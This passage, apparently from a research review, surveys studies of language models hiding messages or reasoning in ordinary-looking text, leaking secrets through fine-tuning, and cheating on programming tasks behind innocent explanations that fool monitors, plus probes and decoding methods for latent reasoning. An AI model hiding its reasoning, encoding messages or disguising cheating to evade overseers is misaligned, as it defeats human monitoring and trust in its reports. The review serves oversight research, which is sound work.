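| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not by 21,000 | 1,900 | Not by 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not by 2,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

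Not all models learned steganographic reasoning, and those that did needed between 2.4 and 20 times as much training for it as for steganographic messaging. Inkling failed to learn it despite having 975 billion parameters. The ability can also appear abruptly. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B got no complete sequence of nine totals right in the first 4,300 steps. It got less than 10 per cent of sequences right at about step 9,500, then passed 90 per cent within roughly 900 more steps. A test at step 9,000 would have given a developer little warning that the model was about to learn the skill.

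The researchers meant these results as an upper bound, because they deliberately taught the behaviour and used simple calculations. But they tested frontier models only with examples in the prompt, the weakest of the three methods. A scheme that works in any text and is as convenient as the packing puzzle may also exist, although they think this is unlikely.

### Whether a model reads its own hidden notes

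Schulz and colleagues tested whether models used their hidden notes by changing one value in a model's own text and letting it continue. For example, if the hidden task is to keep a running total modulo 3 of the numbers 2, 2, 1 and 2, the correct totals are 2, 1, 2 and 1. If the researchers change the second total from 1 to 2, a model that uses its notes will continue with 0 and 2, while a model that computes the totals internally will still continue with 2 and 1.

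The two models that had learned the packing puzzle through reinforcement learning carried the error forward in 84 and 71 per cent of later values. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which was fine-tuned on running totals, only 2.5 per cent of later values followed the error when the researchers changed the first total. The share rose to 45 per cent for an error in the fourth total and to between 80 and 95 per cent for errors in later totals. The model can therefore compute at most about three or four steps internally, which is roughly where the unsuccessful models began to guess.

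Models trained identically did not always behave the same way. On running totals, 53 per cent of Inkling-Small's later values followed the error and 24 per cent returned to the correct totals. For Nemotron-3-Super, 28 per cent followed the error and 43 per cent returned. Inkling-Small was mainly using its notes, while Nemotron-3-Super was mainly recomputing, yet a text monitor would have received the same kind of answer from both. The test is limited because changing a value creates a situation that did not occur in the model's training. It shows which source prevails when the notes and the internal calculation disagree, but a model may use both when they agree.

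### Other attempts to elicit hidden reasoning

In *NEST*, Karpov separates the same two skills and reaches a similar conclusion with different tasks. He gave 34 models a sequence of numbers to embed in answers to everyday opinion questions. Many scored close to zero, but Claude Opus 4.5 embedded eight single digits without error in every trial. It did worse when the digits formed longer numbers, and no model correctly embedded a sequence of 16 or more digits. Average accuracy rose from 43 per cent for Claude Opus 4 to 55 per cent for Opus 4.5, so the ability to hide a given message may be growing with each generation.

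Karpov tested hidden reasoning in five Claude and GPT models with arithmetic, equations and mazes. He adjusted the difficulty for each model and kept problems that it could solve with written reasoning but not when answering immediately. He counted a success only if the model got the hidden answer right, the monitor detected nothing, and the model failed the same problem both when answering immediately and when writing 400 dots first. The success rate was zero in most of the 18 combinations of model and problem type, and at most 11 per cent in the rest.

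Models solved more problems with dots than with notes hidden in prose. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems only with dots and none only with hidden notes. The gap was smallest for GPT-5.4-mini, which solved 14 only with dots and 11 only with hidden notes. The comparison favored the dots in two ways, because a model using them had no second question to answer and didn't have to get past the monitor. Even so, models that don't benefit from hidden notes have little reason to depend on them.

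*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian et al., 2025) found that models could not pass short messages unnoticed under standard conditions, but could with additional help. It also reported early signs of encoded reasoning on a simple direction-tracking task. GPT-4.5 got about 75.5 per cent of answers right while trying to encode its steps subtly, compared with 72.1 per cent without encoding.

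Schulz and colleagues noticed that the encoding instructions explained the hidden task more fully than the prompt used for comparison. GPT-4.5 is no longer available, so they repeated the experiment with seven models of similar ability. Adding the missing explanation, without any request to encode, improved six models by 3.6 to 8.3 percentage points. With that correction, one of the two schemes gave no benefit to any model. The other improved two models by about 4 and 5 points in a larger rerun, but their texts did not contain the hidden steps. Decoding the texts did no better than chance, and those that happened to decode better weren't more likely to end in a correct answer. The instruction to encode may just have made the models go through the task one step at a time.

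Baherwani and colleagues tested whether hidden reasoning emerges without a prescribed scheme. They gave Qwen3-235B two school mathematics problems in one prompt and used reinforcement learning to reward it for working on the second while appearing to reason about the first. The model never learned to do this. When the reward favoured short reasoning on the second problem, removing the reasoning about the first did not reduce accuracy on the second. When the reward included a monitor, a single random token could adequately replace the reasoning about the first. Training always raised the reward in some easier way. Like the experiments above, this one tested only behaviour, and none of these studies looked for hidden steps in the activations.

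### Reading a secret from the activations

Most of the available work on activations concerns hidden messages rather than hidden reasoning. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) describes an organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own servers to keep its data from leaving, but somebody has fine-tuned the model to leak. Whenever a prompt contains a four-letter secret, the model writes a fluent answer whose wording conveys those letters to anyone with the key. Statistical tests on the text are a poor defence, because ordinary fine-tuning also changes a model's word choices, often by more than hiding the message would.

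The researchers instead recorded activations while each model wrote 1,000 answers to prompts in a different style from the training data, each containing a different secret. To represent a defender who has worked out the encoding scheme, they trained 32 probes per layer, one for each bit of the message. At the last layer, these probes were usually 95 to 100 per cent accurate on the fine-tuned models and about 60 per cent accurate on the original ones. In the middle layers, the fine-tuned and original models were generally hard to tell apart.

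This has limited use, because the final activation determines the next token and a defender who knows the scheme can already read the bits from the tokens. The researchers' other probe does not require knowledge of the scheme. It uses the activations across all 32 output tokens to predict the secret's embedding, the vector that represents its letters inside the model. For one version of Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between the predicted and true embeddings rose from 0.18 before fine-tuning to 0.51 afterwards. The researchers report that their probes were up to 33 per cent more accurate on fine-tuned models than on the original ones.

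Two controls make the result more convincing. To test whether the signal came from training a model only to leak, the researchers replaced a quarter of the training examples with ordinary instructions. Accuracy on individual bits stayed at 96 per cent or higher in 15 of 16 configurations. They also trained models to transmit a scrambled message from which nobody could recover the secret. The probe for the secret's embedding still distinguished these models from the originals, except for a version of Ministral-8B trained by updating all its weights. The bit probes worked in only three of eight cases. The secret can therefore be easier to find in the activations than in the output.

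Training this probe requires prompts that contain known secrets of the right kind. Interpreting its score also requires the original model for comparison, because the secret is already in the prompt and some of it appears in any model's activations. The method is therefore better suited to testing a suspect model before deployment than to judging a single message.

*Now You (Still) See Me*, a follow-up by Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026), sets an explicit threshold. Across five open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, at least one of two probes, a linear probe and a small neural network, flagged every model that the researchers had trained simply to leak. Each probe missed one model that the other caught. The researchers chose the threshold to give a 5 per cent false-positive rate on repeated measurements of the original models. This rate does not show how often a model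 fine-tuned for a harmless purpose would trigger it. Further training can remove the signal, though a narrower set of test prompts restored it.

Probes can read other hidden information just as easily, even when it plays no part in the current task. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes models fine-tuned to keep a particular word secret, in which linear probes identified the word almost perfectly even when the conversation was about something else. The paper interprets this as a lasting trace of the secret in the model, not as evidence that the model was using it. A monitor that treated every readable secret as a sign of hidden reasoning would raise an alarm throughout these unrelated conversations.

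### A readable solution in the wrong place

*Steganography via internal activations is already possible in small language models* shows how a readout can mislead about where a calculation takes place. The researchers asked Llama-3.2-3B to chat about a general topic, such as the esports industry, while silently solving two equations with two unknowns, and then to give the value of x. Alongside the model, they trained a small network, called a translator, to turn the model's final activations over the chat tokens into a written solution of the equations.

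It largely succeeded. The output set out the steps in the right order, multiplying each equation, subtracting one from the other and dividing, but it always contained at least one arithmetic mistake. The steps didn't always match the answer either. One output gave 48 / 6 = −2, which is wrong, although −2 was the correct value of x. Apparently the model already had the answer and copied it into the solution.

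To find out where the model did the calculation, the researchers replaced some of its activations with those from the original model, which had not learned this task. When they replaced the activations over the equations in the prompt, but not at the line break after them, the translator still produced a recognisable solution, though the numbers became unreliable. When they replaced only the activations at the line break, the solution was nonsense. The important calculation had therefore finished, or at least come together, before the model wrote the first word of its chat.

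A separate analysis of how information flows between tokens supported this finding. The researchers then tried to push the calculation into the chat by penalising changes to the activations over the equations, but the calculation did not move. Training became unstable, the translator's error more than doubled, and the model often failed to produce a proper chat.

The chat tokens contained a readable message about the calculation, but not the calculation itself. An overseer using a probe trained only on those tokens might have concluded that the model was solving equations while discussing esports. An overseer who looked only for computation at those tokens would have found none and missed the computation on the prompt.

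The experiment also makes the hidden message easier to read than it would be for an outsider. Training adjusted the model and the translator together, so the model learned to arrange its activations in a form that this translator could use. The experiment doesn't show that another probe would have learned to read the message, or that the model itself used it. It also doesn't meet the definition of steganographic reasoning, because the chat text did not have to carry the message.

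### Disguised intent

A model can also write misleading reasoning without encoding anything in it. For example, a model might cheat on a programming test and describe its cheating as an ordinary solution. An overseer wants to know whether the model is cheating, but there may be no hidden sequence of values to recover.

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, presented at a 2026 ICML workshop, studies open models that were rewarded during training both for completing a task and for satisfying a monitor that read their reasoning. The models learned to cheat behind innocent-looking explanations. One set of tasks consisted of basic programming problems with honest solutions, while in the other a model could earn the reward only by cheating. Linear probes on the activations at the reasoning tokens kept high recall after the models had learned to fool the monitor, meaning that they still caught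 most of the cheating. Judging the probes as monitors would also require knowing how often they flagged honest solutions, since a probe that flags everything has perfect recall.

The study also reports that cheating makes activations at the reasoning tokens diverge from those at the answer tokens. If so, probe position matters here too, and a probe trained on answer tokens may not work well on reasoning tokens.

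An overseer could instead probe the monitoring model. In *A False Average* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B read records of a programming agent's reasoning and actions, including some where the agent cheated and its reasoning had been rewritten to sound innocent. The two models' verdicts separated cheating from legitimate solutions with AUROCs of only 0.57 and 0.69, while linear probes on the models' activations reached 0.94 and 0.98.

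*A False Average* advises against concluding that the monitors recognised the cheating but didn't report it because of the explanation. When the 8B probe had only the agent's actions, its AUROC was 0.78, so the rest of its advantage came from the rewritten reasoning. The rewriting might have left stylistic traces that a probe can detect whether or not the monitor represents anything as cheating. The researchers also added an openly destructive action to some records, and a monitor caught it every time, however innocent the accompanying explanation. This result doesn't explain what the probe detects when the action looks harmless.

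In both studies, a successful probe gives a probability that the model is cheating. That may be enough for an overseer to stop the model, but it doesn't show how the model planned the deception or what the model might do next. There is also no reason to expect a probe for cheating to respond to a hidden running total, unless the calculation is part of the cheating.

### What a probe should find

No published study seems to have decoded true steganographic reasoning from activations. In their cipher study, Fang and Marks remarked that researchers had paid little attention to interpretability tools for concealed reasoning in general. Researchers also had nothing suitable to study, as Schulz and colleagues know of no demonstration of steganographic reasoning before their own. Several of the models they trained to do it are open-weight, so others could now repeat the training and record the activations.

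The experiments on messages and filler tokens suggest what to look for. A paragraph about gardening could record each of the earlier running totals, 2, 1, 2 and 1, with an inconspicuous mark.

| Case | When the later totals become readable | Effect of changing an early mark |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden message | Before the paragraph starts, because the prompt contains them | Later marks stay correct |
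| Calculation completed first, then recorded | Before the paragraph starts, at the tokens of the hidden question | Later marks stay correct |
| Steganographic reasoning | One at a time, each after the previous mark | Later marks and the final answer change to match |
| Disguised intent | Never, since there are no totals; a probe can only detect a property such as cheating | None, since there are no marks |

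The timing of a probe's readout separates these cases better than its accuracy does. A probe could identify the fourth total perfectly just before the model records it, whether the model computed the total or copied it from the prompt. But if the model is reasoning through the text, a probe should not find the fourth total before the third mark exists. Readouts can reveal this kind of order. Brauer and colleagues found values that appeared one after another over filler tokens.

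Running totals are a poor choice for the actual experiment, however. A transformer can compute them in parallel, so a probe might be able to read all four before the paragraph starts, even in a model that would need its notes for a longer sequence. The shell game is a better test if it has more moves than the model can follow internally.

A probe may also learn to read the third total from the third mark itself, because the activations at that token reflect the mark once the model has written it. The probe would then be decoding the text indirectly. Researchers can use messaging as a control by giving a model the same totals in the prompt and asking for the same kind of paragraph. The two sets of texts would carry the same marks and differ only in whether the model had to compute the totals. If a probe responds equally to both, it detects the hidden totals but provides no evidence of reasoning.

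To test for a causal link between the text and the activations, researchers could then change the third mark and check whether the probe's reading of the fourth total changes before the model writes it, and whether the final answer changes too. If both follow the altered mark, the model is using the hidden text as working memory. If neither does, the calculation happened elsewhere, and researchers would next examine the tokens of the hidden question.

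## Continuous latent thought and whether models use it

In continuous latent thought, the model's only working memory between question and answer is a series of vectors, so an overseer has no text to read. But decoding those vectors provides little oversight if the model reaches its answer some other way. Experiments on small models suggest that they often solve logic puzzles without relying on the vectors, but rely on them more for arithmetic.

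### Coconut, CODI and Huginn

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, built Coconut by changing what a language model receives as its next input. Normally this is the input vector, or embedding, of the token just chosen. In latent mode, it is the final activation h:

text mode: next input = embedding(token chosen from softmax(W · h))

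latent mode: next input = h

A special token opens latent mode and another closes it, usually after a fixed number of vectors. To teach a model to use its own activations as input, the researchers start with written solutions and replace the steps one at a time, beginning with the first. For the sum used earlier (add 17 and 26, double the result, subtract 9), with two vectors per step, the stages would be:

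| Stage | What stands between question and answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | "17 + 26 = 43. Twice 43 is 86. 86 − 9 = 77." |
| 1 | Two vectors, then "Twice 43 is 86. 86 − 9 = 77." |
| 2 | Four vectors, then "86 − 9 = 77." |
| 3 | Six vectors |

Training penalises mistakes in the remaining text and the answer but sets no target for the vectors. At stage 1, the model can predict "Twice 43 is 86" more easily if the vectors make 43 available, but training doesn't require them to encode the step they replaced.

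The gradual replacement was essential. Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small, old model, on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. It solved 34.1 per cent of the problems with Coconut, 16.5 per cent when answering immediately and 42.9 per cent when writing out its steps. Without gradual replacement, it solved only 14.4 per cent with Coconut.

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, suspected that models forget earlier lessons as they move through the stages, so they trained in a single stage. One model plays both teacher and student. As teacher, it learns to write the worked solution and the answer. As student, it produces six vectors and then the answer. Both versions end with the prompt "The answer is:", and training pulls the student's activation at the colon towards the teacher's at every layer:

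alignment loss = average over layers of |h(teacher) − h(student)|

The teacher's activation is a fixed target in this term, so the term changes only the student's activation. With GPT-2, CODI solved 43.7 per cent of the GSM8K problems, almost the same as the 44.1 per cent with written steps. Without the alignment loss, it solved 24.5 per cent. The researchers also removed the last step from the teacher's solution, because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it, leaving little reasoning in the activation at the colon. Keeping that step reduced the student's accuracy to 31.7 per cent. As with Coconut, training does not specify what any of the student's six vectors should contain.

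In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained Huginn-3.5B on 800 billion tokens. The model repeats layers instead of adding positions. An input passes through two opening blocks, loops through the same four blocks as many times as the user chooses, and leaves through two closing blocks. Sixteen loops give an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 blocks. Each loop receives the output of the opening blocks and the result of the previous loop, with random noise in place of that result in the first loop. The number of loops varied at random during training. *Multimodal Latent Reasoning via Hierarchical Visual Cues Injection* (2026) notes that learning signals passed back only through the last eight loops.

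Huginn does not need worked solutions for training. It still writes a token after each set of loops, so it can reason both in text and in its loops. Geiping and colleagues report that extra loops improve its scores on reasoning benchmarks, sometimes dramatically.

Looping doesn't seem to replace written reasoning, however. When Lu and colleagues made Huginn answer GSM8K problems without written steps, its accuracy rose from 3.1 per cent with four loops to 4.9 per cent with 32, and didn't improve further with 256. With written steps, it scored 24.9 per cent under the strictest scoring. They also examined 67 short sums that Huginn got right, to see whether the intermediate value became prominent in the activations before the answer did. Both rose quickly in prominence over the first few loops, with the answer ahead. The researchers acknowledge that their readouts could have missed a subtler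 form of step-by-step reasoning.

### Stopping the latent reasoning early

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested how much Coconut and CODI depend on their latent vectors by ending latent mode after zero to five of the usual six. They recorded how much of the latent reasoning a model needed before its answer settled on the one it gave after all six. For comparison, they also cut written reasoning short after each step.

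The experiments used GSM8K and two sets of logic puzzles about invented categories, ProsQA and PrOntoQA. A ProsQA puzzle might state, among many irrelevant statements, that Tom is a bompus, every bompus is a wumpus and every wumpus is a zhorpus. The model has to work out that Tom is a zhorpus. The table gives the average percentage of the reasoning that each model needed.

| Task | Base model | Written steps | Coconut | CODI |
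|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-2 | 99.3 | 69.0 | 53.6 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.2 1B | 90.6 | 22.5 | 37.7 |
| ProsQA | GPT-2 | 97.7 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| ProsQA | Llama 3.2 1B | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| PrOntoQA | GPT-2 | 47.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| PrOntoQA | Llama 3.2 1B | 54.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

On the logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer without any latent vectors. On arithmetic they needed some of the vectors, but models that reasoned in text needed a larger share of their reasoning.

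In a second test, Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced each vector with the average vector for that position across many other questions. This removes everything specific to the question but still gives the model a familiar kind of input. Accuracy on the logic puzzles changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. On GSM8K, it fell by 31.5 points for CODI with GPT-2, 26 for Coconut with GPT-2 and 25 for CODI with Llama, but only 5.8 for Coconut with Llama. The vectors in the first three models evidently contain information needed for the answer, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe could often decode intermediate results from those vectors.

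### How much comes from the training data

On ProsQA, Coconut with GPT-2 solved 98 per cent of the puzzles, while a GPT-2 trained to answer immediately solved 76 per cent. This gap could exist even if the vectors do nothing, because Coconut saw worked solutions during training and the other model saw only questions and answers.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore used a method from Cywiński and colleagues to train single models to answer in three modes: immediately, after latent vectors, or after written steps. Each model learned all three modes from the same data, and a control token selected which one it used. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

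| Model | GSM8K: immediate | GSM8K: latent | GSM8K: written | ProsQA: immediate | ProsQA: latent | ProsQA: written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 22.4 | 22.1 | 41.3 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 88.2 |
| Coconut, Llama 3.2 1B | 29.2 | 30.1 | 59.4 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.4 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 27.8 | 33.7 | 37.2 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 72.6 |
| CODI, Llama 3.2 1B | 36.1 | 33.7 | 53.6 | 96.8 | 96.4 | 94.8 |

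On ProsQA, latent vectors made essentially no difference once the model had also learned from worked solutions. The original Coconut experiments had already suggested this. Coconut solved 97.0 per cent of the ProsQA puzzles. When Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 in the same stages but with meaningless pause tokens in place of the vectors, it solved 96.6 per cent. With nothing in place of the removed steps, it solved 95.5 per cent.

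The arithmetic results are harder to interpret. In the three-mode models, latent vectors clearly helped only CODI with GPT-2, by 5.9 points. For CODI with Llama, Cywiński and colleagues had measured a gain of 4.9 points, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured a loss of 2.4 points. Both results are far below the 24.7-point advantage that Shen and colleagues found by comparing separately trained models. However, the averaging test showed that separately trained models can depend heavily on their vectors. Hao and colleagues also found that Coconut solved 34.1 per cent of GSM8K problems, compared with 24.1 per cent for pause tokens.

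A model may come to depend on latent vectors because its training gave it no other way to answer, even if it could have learned to do much of the same work without them. But the three-mode training may also have made the models worse at latent reasoning. Coconut with GPT-2 solved 33.1 per cent of the arithmetic problems when trained only for latent reasoning, but 22.1 per cent in latent mode after three-mode training. The control is therefore more convincing for the logic puzzles, where latent accuracy stayed high, than for arithmetic.

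### Placeholders or working steps

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* that Coconut's latent vectors are placeholders. They trained four models with seven or eight billion parameters to use five latent vectors, then tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They swapped the latent vectors between questions and, for comparison, did the same with written reasoning. With Llama 3 8B, swapping written reasoning reduced accuracy from 62.8 to 43.4 per cent, while swapping latent vectors left it at about 61 per cent. Across the four models, swapping changed between 8 and 23 per cent of answers for latent vectors and between 53 and 75 per cent for written reasoning.

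They also tried to give the models a cheerful persona by pushing their activations in a direction that a probe had associated with cheerfulness. Pushing on the written reasoning of Llama 3 8B raised the share of cheerful answers from 26 to 100 per cent, while pushing on the latent vectors raised it only from 3 to 3.75 per cent. The comparison probably favours written reasoning, because it usually has many more than five tokens to push on.

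In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (February 2026), Li, Bai and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They set one of a model's six latent vectors to zero and counted how often the answer changed. On GSM8K, it changed in 10 to 20 per cent of cases or more for several models, and some vectors mattered much more than others. On a set of commonsense questions, the rate mostly stayed below 10 per cent. They also read an answer from the model after each vector. The number of problems with a correct answer soon stopped growing on the commonsense questions, but on GSM8K it often kept growing up to the sixth vector.

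Zeroing a vector can exaggerate how much a model depends on it, because the model never encounters a vector of zeros in training. This happened with Kshirsagar's chess model. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's averaging test avoids this problem, and it showed the same difference between arithmetic and other tasks.

The type of task explains much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues had trained their models in latent reasoning only on PrOntoQA, one of the two puzzle sets where Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that models don't use their vectors. That training was unlikely to make the models rely on the vectors for exam questions, many of which test knowledge more than calculation.

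How much the vectors matter also depends on the model. Li and colleagues found that answers changed less often in stronger models, up to Qwen3-4B, the largest they tested. In the averaging test, Coconut suffered much less damage with Llama than with GPT-2, but CODI only slightly less. A larger model may be able to do more of a short calculation in one pass, and so need the vectors less. Zhang and colleagues used the largest models, but their training and test questions also differed, so their results cannot isolate the effect of size. To do that, researchers would need to train a model of that size on arithmetic with latent vectors and repeat the swap.

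Zhang and colleagues also claim that Coconut encourages models to exploit shortcuts. They trained Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions for which C was the right answer about 75 per cent of the time. On a balanced test, about 70 per cent of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with about 30 per cent after balanced training. In another experiment, each training question came with a passage that hinted at the answer. The trained model was nearly always right when the passage favoured the correct answer, right 13 per cent of the time with no passage, and almost never right when the passage favoured a wrong one.

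These effects are large, but the researchers report no comparison with a model trained on the same biased data to reason in text, which might have learned the same shortcuts. Errors caused by the misleading passages rose from 20 per cent after the first round of training, which used only text, to nearly 100 per cent after the second, which introduced latent vectors. But the second round also gave the model more practice on the biased data. The researchers describe their explanation of why Coconut would favour shortcuts as largely speculative.

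Li and colleagues' results also suggest that an overseer should not read latent vectors as a sequence of sentences. They measured how changing one step altered the answer that the model would give at each later step. In written reasoning, the main effect was usually on the next step, while in latent reasoning it was often on a step further ahead. In Coconut, changing an early vector often had its main effect on the last one.

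### The dispute over parallel search

Hao and colleagues claimed that a latent vector can keep several lines of reasoning open at once, whereas a written step commits the model to one. They argued that Coconut performs something like a breadth-first search, which explores all the branches from a starting point before going deeper into any of them.

Hao and colleagues draw their evidence from ProsQA. In one puzzle, they made the model switch to text after a single latent vector and measured the probability it gave to each possible next category. "Lempus" led with 0.33, ahead of three alternatives. After two vectors, the model gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which is reached through "grimpus", one of those alternatives, so it had not committed to "lempus" after the first vector. Across the test set, the model spread its probability over several categories after the first vector and concentrated it more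 after the second. They suggest that waiting helps because categories near the end of a branch are easier to judge, and the model's estimates were more accurate there.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe reply that the model doesn't need this search, since it gives the same answers to ProsQA puzzles without latent vectors. They also note that Coconut was trained to continue in text after one or two vectors, so asking it to do so may elicit a written search it wouldn't otherwise do. In their own analysis, the category that a vector favoured most was the model's final answer, which suggests that the model settles on an answer early instead of comparing branches. They accept that it may search while it reads the puzzle, or when it can use all its vectors. If it searches while reading, an overseer would have to look at the activations on the puzzle text.

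Zhu and colleagues show theoretically how Coconut could implement such a search, with each vector holding an average of all the categories reachable in a given number of steps. They found signs of this in a two-layer model they trained from scratch. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) may explain the conflicting results. As Dilgren and Wiegreffe summarise it, models trained from scratch to use latent reasoning search in parallel on ProsQA, while pretrained models fine-tuned to use it don't. It is unclear whether models with more than two layers also search in parallel when trained from scratch.

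A vector could also hold competing answers without searching through them. Li and colleagues took yes-or-no questions that a model answered inconsistently across repeated attempts, and measured support for the less favoured answer after each latent vector. When they scored the two answers in the usual answer format, one dominated from early on, but when they passed the vector into a separate prompt, both kept substantial support until the last step. An overseer using only the first readout would think the model had settled on an answer sooner than its activations suggest.

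### Scale, cost and adoption

All this evidence comes from small models. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, Huginn has 3.5 billion, and the largest models in Zhang and colleagues' tests have 8 billion. Most of them had learned to reason in text before researchers added latent vectors by fine-tuning them on worked solutions. Huginn instead learned to loop during pretraining. Results from the fine-tuned models may not carry over to systems built like Huginn.

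Compute and memory requirements may limit how far developers take the approach. Training Coconut with six vectors requires seven sequential forward passes, because each vector depends on the one before. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that every extra loop in a looped model adds a full pass through the shared layers. Standard implementations also store separate attention data for each loop, so sixteen loops need sixteen times as much memory for this data as one loop. But latent reasoning can be much faster than written reasoning. With GPT-2, CODI answered a GSM8K problem in 0.06 seconds, compared with 0.36 seconds for a model that wrote its reasoning in full sentences.

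Outsiders cannot inspect a closed frontier model to see whether it uses continuous latent thought, so they depend on what its developer discloses. OpenAI's chief scientist put GPT-6 Astra within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. That limit would leave room for perhaps one or two latent vectors between written tokens, but not a long chain of them.

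## Recovering the steps of latent thought

Researchers have decoded complete worked solutions from the latent vectors of small models, mostly for school arithmetic problems. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched only the GSM8K problems, because their models didn't need latent vectors for the logic puzzles. They read each vector with the logit lens and kept the ten highest-ranked tokens.

### Searching for a known solution

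In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes per crossword and 5 minutes per sudoku, and the question is how long she spends on 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The worked solution has three steps: 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The table shows the lens readings when Coconut, built on GPT-2, solved this problem. Six vectors give seven readings because the model produces one more activation after processing the last vector.

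| Reading | Relevant numbers among the top tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 10 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | None, only words such as "whereas" and "plus" |
| 4 | 5 and 8 |
| 5 | 40 |
| 6 | 30 |
| 7 | 70 |

To check many problems automatically, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a search they call backtracking, which works backwards from the answer. For example, if the answer is 70 and the model needs a 30 and a 40 to reach it, the search looks for both in earlier readings. Once it finds the 40 in reading 5, it looks for a 5 and an 8 before that, and so on. It succeeds only if it finds every number in an order the model could have used. It ignores the operations, because the lens rarely shows whether the model is adding or multiplying.

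For Coconut with GPT-2, the search found the original worked solution in 54 per cent of the problems that the model answered correctly. Most problems have several valid solutions, and accepting any known one raised the rate to 65 per cent. The rate rose to 93 per cent when the search could also take numbers, such as the 10 and the 3, from the question instead of the vectors. This is reasonable because the model can attend to the question at any time. The other three models (Coconut with Llama 3.2 1B, and CODI with either base model) seem to store results but not the numbers that go into them. Their rates were 65 to 71 per cent with question numbers allowed and 8 to 17 per cent without.

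With ten tokens in each of seven readings, a search has many chances to succeed by luck. To measure this, the researchers searched for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. Even with five such solutions per problem and numbers from the question allowed, the search found one of them in only 2 to 8 per cent of cases. But those solutions contain unrelated numbers. A harder control would combine the right problem's numbers in ways a correct solution doesn't need, such as 10 × 8 = 80, and measure how often the lens returns those results too.

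The search also found a correct solution in 24 to 36 per cent of the problems that the models got wrong. In one of these, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, so she must have started with $60. The lens returned 40 and later 60, but it ranked 140 above 60, and the model answered 140. The model had apparently added the $40 allowance to the $100 instead of subtracting it, but the search still counted the correct solution as found.

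Some failures came from the search rather than the model. In a problem about crabs, the model added three numbers at once, so an intermediate sum in the listed solution never appeared. In another, it represented 30 per cent as "30", while the listed solution had 30/100. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore treat their rates as a lower bound on how much of the reasoning is readable.

Longer solutions were much harder to find. With question numbers allowed, the rate for Coconut with GPT-2 fell from 99 per cent on two-step problems to 38 per cent on five-step problems, and the rate for CODI with GPT-2 fell from 85 to 20 per cent. A five-step solution requires finding four intermediate values instead of one, but this would lower Coconut's rate only to 96 per cent if each value appeared 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute the decline to the models'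 limited capacity for long solutions. The rates began to fall beyond three steps, and Coconut with GPT-2 had learned to replace three written steps with two vectors each, so it may not have had enough vectors for longer solutions.

### Proposing steps and testing them

Backtracking requires a list of correct solutions, which an overseer usually won't have. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's other method, forward chaining, generates possible steps and tests each one by changing a number in the question.

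They illustrate the method with a CODI model built on Llama. In the question, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals given out. The highest-ranked number in the third reading was 17, so the method treats this reading as holding the result of a step. It then searches for ways to make 17 from the numbers in the question and in earlier readings, and finds two, 5 + 22 − 10 and 22 − 5. The table shows how changes to the question distinguish between the two.

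| Change to the question | Expected if 5 + 22 − 10 | Expected if 22 − 5 | Lens reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 medals become 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 fewer becomes 6 fewer | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 times becomes 20 times | 7 | 17 | 17 |

The method rejects 5 + 22 − 10 and keeps 22 − 5. It then finds 22 + 17 = 39 in the fifth reading and 39 × 10 = 390 at the answer, and joins the three steps into a solution.

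The method applies three tests to each step. For Coconut with GPT-2, it found a solution for 93 per cent of correct answers when every step had to pass at least one test, 84 per cent when every step had to pass two, and 67 per cent when every step had to pass all three. For wrong answers, the rate was up to 62 percentage points lower. The researchers suggest that a model is more likely to make a mistake when it skips steps. If so, an overseer could place less trust in an answer when the method finds no solution for it. Using Llama instead of GPT-2 made little difference for CODI but lowered Coconut's rate by up to 49 percentage points. This fits the finding that Coconut with Llama depends little on the content of its vectors.

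A failed test doesn't always mean that the proposed step is wrong, because the model may miscalculate the altered problem. When Izzy had 6 fewer medals, the combined total should have been 38, but the lens returned 40 and the model answered 400. Here the reading correctly predicted the model's mistake.

The medals example also gives some reason to doubt the recovered order of steps. The highest-ranked number in the second reading was 39, the combined total, before 17 had appeared. The method couldn't build 39 from the numbers available then, so it skipped that reading and placed 17 before 39. The model may instead have computed the total directly from the question and represented Izzy's share afterwards.

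Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that the models use the recovered solutions. Changing 22 to 23 in the question shows that the vector depends on the question in the expected way, but not that the answer depends on the vector. The model could calculate 17 in the vector and separately calculate the answer from the question, and every test would give the same result. To rule this out, researchers have to change the vector without changing the question.

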